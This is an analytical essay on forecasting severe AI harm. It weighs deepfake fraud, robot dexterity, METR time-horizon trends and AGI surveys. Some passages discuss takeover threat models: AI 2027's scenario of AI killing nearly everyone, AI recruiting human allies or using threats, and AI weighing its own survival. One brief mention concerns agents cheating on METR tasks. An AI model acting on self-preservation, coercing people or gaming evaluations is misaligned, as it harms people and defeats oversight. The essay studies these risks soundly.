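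Fraud offers clearer evidence of lasting harm. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million ($25 million) and learned of the fraud only after contacting the head office.

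The fakes had to fool one person for one call. At a hypothetical $1,000 per attempt, a success on this scale would pay for about 25,000 failures. The case is good evidence of how much damage one success can do, but nobody knows how often such scams work, because companies have little reason to publicize the ones they catch.

Political advertising is harder to judge. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports one count of this spending for the November midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. That implies only about $60,000 in 2024, so the earlier count may have missed a good deal. The ads included harmless substitutes for stock footage as well as a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with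 AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

The spending shows that campaigns found the ads worth buying, perhaps because they were cheap to make, but not that the ads changed any votes. Older research gives some reason to doubt that they did. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people vote for in general elections was zero. Those experiments came before convincing AI video, and an effect too small for them to detect can still decide a close race.

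In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that about half of the 78 uses of AI they examined in elections around the world were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Better pictures may therefore add less to political deception than to fraud, where the fake has to resemble someone the victim knows. Fraud is also simpler to defend against, because a company can stop even a perfect fake video call by requiring staff to call back on a known number before sending money.

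## What forecasters infer from failures and from fast progress

People who think severe harm from AI is far off often point to robots that can't make a bed. But drones, software attacks and fake video calls have already done harm without any such robot, so the failure alone doesn't support the conclusion. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

- AI skills advance together, so if robots can't make a bed, AI must be weak in other ways too.

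- Causing severe harm takes the skill that robots lack.

- Progress on that skill is slow.

- The failures show real inability, rather than a lack of trying or a bad test.

The argument that robots' failures at physical tasks imply low near-term risk depends on those failures reflecting real inability and on progress being slow. It also requires either that causing harm takes dexterity or that skills advance together, so that poor dexterity suggests weakness in the skills that harm does require.

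The claim that skills advance together has the least support, since AI has progressed much faster in mathematics than in housework. The skills are somewhat connected, because GPT-6 Astra can also direct robots and a better language model helps a robot plan. But a robot's trouble with a pillow is weak evidence about how well a model writes code.

An AI would need dexterous robots to cause harm only if it acted without human help. Soldiers, criminals and beginners in a laboratory who use AI can do the physical work themselves.

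Many failures don't show that a system is incapable of a task, because either nobody had seriously tried it or the system only needed a clearer instruction. A failure is much stronger evidence of inability when several capable teams have tried hard for years. That is true of human-level dexterity, but not of many individual chores.

Robots quickly got better at simulated housework in 2026, and Holson cut his estimate for home robots to at least six years. Rodney Brooks makes the most careful case that progress will be slow.

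### Brooks's record

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. For some developments he gave a date before which they would not happen, for some a date by which they would, and for some he wrote "not in my lifetime." In January 2026 he judged that the predictions had held up pretty well, though he had been a little too optimistic overall.

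Brooks's forecasting record is good, but less impressive than it seems. Most of his predictions are of the "no earlier than" kind, which come true if nothing happens before the stated date. Someone who doubted every fashionable technology would score well in any decade when most of those technologies disappointed. Brooks also grades himself, and he uses a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but that he thinks fall short of the original promise, such as robotaxis that rely on remote helpers.

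By the summer of 2026, Brooks had closed seven of his 2018 predictions before their dates (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). One was that no robot would give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting out of bed and washing, before 2028. He called it correct because nobody had shown a robot that could do even one of these repeatedly. He is very likely right, but the result is still partly a forecast because 2028 has not arrived.

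The predictions with deadlines are a harder test, and some of them look too optimistic. He expected a major city to ban parking and human-driven cars from a sizable area by 2031, and now thinks that prediction is in serious danger of failing. Because his mistakes lean toward optimism, his pessimism about robots is somewhat more credible.

Brooks made his main prediction about robots in the spring of 2025, when he wrote in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He has since added that dexterity may improve markedly before then. So the prediction could come true even if robots do most of the laundry by 2036, much as Marcus's forecast about image generators could come true even if the pictures keep getting better.

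Brooks's rule is that a new technology rarely goes from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in under ten years. Waymo fits this rule well, but robot foundation models may be an exception. Google DeepMind presented one of the first, RT-2, in 2023, and by early 2026 DYNA's robots had folded towels for ten paying clients. Folding towels is a narrow job, though, and the rule may still hold for a robot that does many jobs.

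### Touch, and the best reply

Brooks gives three reasons why current methods won't produce dexterous robots: companies are collecting the wrong data, they are trying to learn the wrong thing, and learning may be the wrong approach altogether. He is confident that the first two will hold for at least ten years but accepts that the third may not.

Companies hope that a network with enough examples will learn dexterity on its own, as networks did with speech, pictures and text. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that in each of those cases engineers had first put the data into a suitable form, and that nobody has done similar work for touch. A typical speech system boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds, and splits each frame into frequency bands. Much of this came from telephone engineers, who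 had spent decades finding out how much of a voice they could discard before listeners stopped understanding it.

Many companies don't record touch when they collect training data for robots. Tesla has had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts, and Figure has announced plans to train its robots on everyday video of people. But human dexterity depends on dense sensors in the fingertips and on a sense of where the body's parts are. A person with numb fingertips can still light a match, but it takes several times as long. Brooks therefore concludes that "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data," as Robotics & Automation News (2025) quotes him.

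The best reply is that robots have already done chores that seemed to need touch. Brooks's essay cites Holson's original list of chores, which includes cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand, to illustrate how far robots had to go. (Brooks discloses that he and Holson were working together at the time.) Physical Intelligence's robots soon did that chore and most of the others without touch sensors. The company used recordings of people steering robots, which are better data than the video of human hands that Brooks mainly criticizes, but these recordings also contained no touch data.

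If touch turns out to be necessary, companies can add it. DSIAC, a US defense information center, described a laboratory hand that combined touch sensing with machine learning and could handle objects in the dark. 1X's new hands also have touch sensors. Neither hand comes close to a human one. Brooks therefore seems right that human-level dexterity is far off, but he underestimated how much housework robots can do without it.

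### How METR measures progress

The best-known evidence of fast progress comes from METR, which measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it works as follows:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average of the successful times is the task's length. For some tasks METR has to estimate it.

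2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Most of the scoring is automatic, but staff also look for runs in which the agent cheated.

3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

4. The length at which the curve passes 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it passes 80%.

The horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person. The people METR times are new to the project, so someone who already knows the code might need much less than two hours.

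If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success at a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In the original paper, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which makes s about 0.86. The table applies that curve to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 40 hours |
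| 80% | 8 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours 7 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| 99% | 12 minutes |

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The bottom rows are therefore only a rough guide, and they may be too optimistic. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, while the longest 80% horizon of any model in April 2026 was an hour and a half, so Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was at least eight times as long as its 80% horizon.

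AI agents would become reliable quickly if the length of the tasks they can complete keeps growing. If that length doubles every four months, an agent that succeeds half the time at a certain kind of task would succeed 80% of the time about nine months later, and 99% of the time after two and a half years. Waymo, by comparison, took far longer to get from its first successes to a public service.

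### The newest values

From 2019 to 2025, 50% horizons doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with new tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

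The individual values are much less certain than the trend. In its older set of tasks, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reports that fixing one modeling mistake lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Systematic errors as large as the differences between people could make horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by only four or five months.

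### Does reliability lag behind ability?

METR finds that 80% horizons have grown about as fast as 50% horizons. This seems to conflict with Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of releases, while success rates rose much more. The difference is largely one of definition. They try to measure reliability separately from the success rate, and average three things:

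- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time it repeats a task.

- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a database changes its format or the user rephrases the request.

- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.

They score safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

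Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent an agent's results are by running each task several times, finding the share p of runs that succeed, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and always fails at the others scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time at every task scores 0, although both have a 50% success rate. Real agents score in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on those, its score would be about 0.67.

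The score can also fall when an agent improves. Suppose the agent with perfect consistency gets better until it succeeds at every task 90% of the time. Its score drops from 1 to 0.64, but nearly everyone would prefer the newer version. So agents could be getting much more useful even if progress on this kind of reliability is slow. The slow progress does suggest that companies can't yet rely on agents to work unsupervised, though the study only covers models up to early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

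An inconsistent agent can pose a greater misuse risk than a consistent one with the same average success rate. If an agent succeeds half the time at every task, an attacker who makes five independent attempts at a task has a 97% chance of at least one success. If the agent instead always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest, retrying the failed tasks doesn't help the attacker.

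### From fast progress to imminent danger

The opposite argument is that AI is improving so quickly that severe harm must be near. It also has four premises:

- The benchmarks measure the abilities that matter.

- Progress will continue at the recent pace.

- It will extend to the abilities needed for severe harm.

- Nothing else stands in the way.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI has units of constant size, like degrees Celsius, which makes it hard to establish whether progress is fast or slow. METR tries to solve this problem by measuring tasks in human time, but the solution is only partial. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one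 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This exaggerated the progress of models passing through the 3-to-30-minute range, but it doesn't undermine the latest results, which are far above that range.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. OpenAI reported that its own agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but the rate was 79% for checking training runs and only 25% for writing code that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

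*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with the benchmark trend. One extrapolation put the leading 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes for agents' work inside OpenAI. Naam discusses the objection that some of the failed tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and the 26.7 hours is an estimate from other benchmarks. Even so, a gap this large is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how much work agents can do alone. If performance on real work improved as fast as the benchmark, it would trail by about two years, but Naam finds that it improved much more slowly between June and October.

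The case for continued fast progress is stronger, because forecasters have recently tended to underestimate it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March that already seemed too conservative (Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about equal to the top of that range. Forecasts about self-driving cars were too optimistic, so underestimates in software don't mean that forecasters are too cautious about everything.

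The most aggressive forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

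Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration that large by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They were right to change their minds after such a surprise. But much of the new forecast rests on one estimate, which METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic had METR redact some of the strongest evidence. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sets a less ambitious goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

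Whether progress will extend to dangerous abilities depends on the ability. METR found exponential trends in other fields too, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In a 2025 comparison, it treated how long Tesla's software drove before a person took over as a kind of horizon. That time grew about sixfold in three years, while doubling every seven months would have given a 35-fold increase.

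AI's judgment also lags behind its coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). This fits the evidence from creative work that AI improves fastest when a computer can check the answer. Cyberattacks should benefit from rapid progress because an attacker can test whether a program breaks into a practice computer, while a plan for a coup or a long campaign of deception is harder to test.

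Better AI usually doesn't remove every obstacle to severe harm. People who want to cause it may lack materials, money or a chance to practice, and defenders use AI too. Fast progress in software is therefore good evidence that cyberattacks will soon become easier, weaker evidence that biological weapons will, and poor evidence that an AI could soon manage without people.

### Forecasts that leave out the physical world

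Many forecasts of very capable AI contain little about robots. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A system could meet this definition without being able to do any physical task.

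| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that most panelists agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Year of AGI, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| Longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 80% horizon of at least 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 |

The 2050 estimate is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, although medians from a group don't combine exactly.

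The panel's short-term forecasts already look too slow. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is an eighth to a fifth of a 40-hour week, it is already five to eight hours. This gives limited reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, because software horizons measure a small part of what the definition of AGI requires.

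Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The surveyed experts gave a similar milestone only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming AGI arrives this century. The survey ended before AI's wave of mathematical results and METR's estimate for Anthropic, so the two groups had different evidence.

Neither milestone is a forecast of when AI could cause severe harm. A model could be very good at attacking computers years before it outperforms lawyers and managers, and a model that meets either definition might still need people for any physical task.

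### Could AI do without people?

Computers need electricity, repairs and eventually new chips, and people provide all three. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, lists the ability to survive without human maintainers among the things an AI would need to cause human extinction. If so, having robots too clumsy to do this work offers protection against that outcome, because an AI that wanted to keep running would have good reason not to kill the people who maintain it.

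This protection matters only if the AI cares about its own survival and understands what that requires. It doesn't help against people who use AI as a weapon, or against harm that leaves most power stations and chip plants working, such as a pandemic that kills millions. An AI might also get people to do the physical work. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems without bodies could recruit human allies. An AI that controlled enough money, or could make credible threats, might not need robots for a long time.

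*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's original scenario, treats robots as a condition for the worst outcome. Its authors include Scott Alexander, who won the bet on image generators. In the scenario, superintelligent AI rapidly expands robot factories from 2028, and in the darker of two endings it kills nearly everyone in 2030, once robots can run the economy. The buildup is fast because the authors assume that AI would greatly speed up both robot design and factory construction.

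The speed of such an expansion would depend mainly on how fast robots could build more robots. Suppose the world has 100,000 robots that can do most factory work. Reaching 100 million takes ten doublings, which is ten years if the number doubles every year and five if it doubles every six months. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argue that fully automated factories could plausibly double in a year or less. They also think AI could first raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers.

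Brooks gives a reason to expect slower growth. Computers became cheap partly because chip makers kept shrinking the parts, but a robot has to be big enough to lift things. He thinks robots might be four times as large as they need to be, which would allow a fourfold cut in price (Wladawsky-Berger (2025)). That seems too pessimistic, because mass production also cuts costs. Ford lowered the price of its Model T from $850 in 1908 to under $300 in the 1920s without making it much smaller. But Brooks is right that robots won't become cheaper anywhere near as fast as computing did.

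### Would AI research speed up robotics?

AI that does research could write robot software, build better simulators and search for better designs. Theophile Gervet of the robotics company Genesis AI expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-term planning for robots, which would let robotics companies focus on tasks that take five to ten minutes.

Other parts of the work are harder to speed up. Agility Robotics's loose cable appeared only after thousands of steps, and more thinking would not have made the robots wear out sooner. Understanding AI expects companies to make legged robots safe eventually, but says faster AI progress won't necessarily help solve the engineering problems involved.

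A simple formula shows how much this matters. If a share f of the work is digital and AI makes that part k times faster, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a robot would normally take ten years to get from the laboratory to customers, and half of that time is digital work. If AI does the digital half ten times faster, the project takes five and a half years. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't reduce it below five. If 80% of the work is digital, a tenfold speedup cuts the total to 2.8 years. So the effect of AI research on robotics depends heavily on how much physical testing better simulations can replace. Simulations have replaced much of the testing for running, but far less for handling soft objects.

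### An illustration with two routes

This example uses invented numbers to show how evidence about robots should affect a risk estimate. Suppose a forecaster divides the ways AI could cause severe harm by 2030 into two routes. The digital route needs only software and people, including people who do laboratory work with AI advice. The physical route needs robots that can work without human help. The forecaster gives the digital route a 10% chance and the physical route a 2% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of harm by at least one route is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98, or 11.8%.

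Suppose robots keep failing at chores for a year, and that this is three times as likely if the physical route will stay closed until 2030 as if it will open. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the physical route will open fall to a third, which lowers its probability from 2% to about 0.7%. The digital route stays at 10%, because robots are equally likely to fail at chores whether or not AI-assisted cyberattacks succeed. If robots instead improve sharply, and that evidence is equally strong in the other direction, the odds on the physical route triple.

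| Evidence about robots | Digital route | Physical route | Harm by at least one route | Mistaken estimate from updating the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 10% | 2% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| They keep failing | 10% | 0.7% | 10.6% | 4.3% |
| They improve sharply | 10% | 5.8% | 15.2% | 28.6% |

The last column shows the result of applying the robot evidence to the total instead of the physical route. The person would then be far too reassured by a bad year for robots and far too alarmed by a good one.

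Someone with different starting estimates would get very different numbers. Evidence about robots matters a lot to someone who thinks AI could do severe harm only by running the physical economy for itself. New laboratory trials and agents' success in realistic attacks are more relevant to someone worried mainly about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The two routes are also less separate when a robot improves because a general-purpose model controls it. If a new version of GPT-6 Astra suddenly became good at housework, part of the reason might be better planning, which would also help with cyberattacks. But testing the model on software tasks would measure that improvement more directly, and a forecaster who had already accounted for those tests shouldn't raise the estimate of digital risk again because of the housework.
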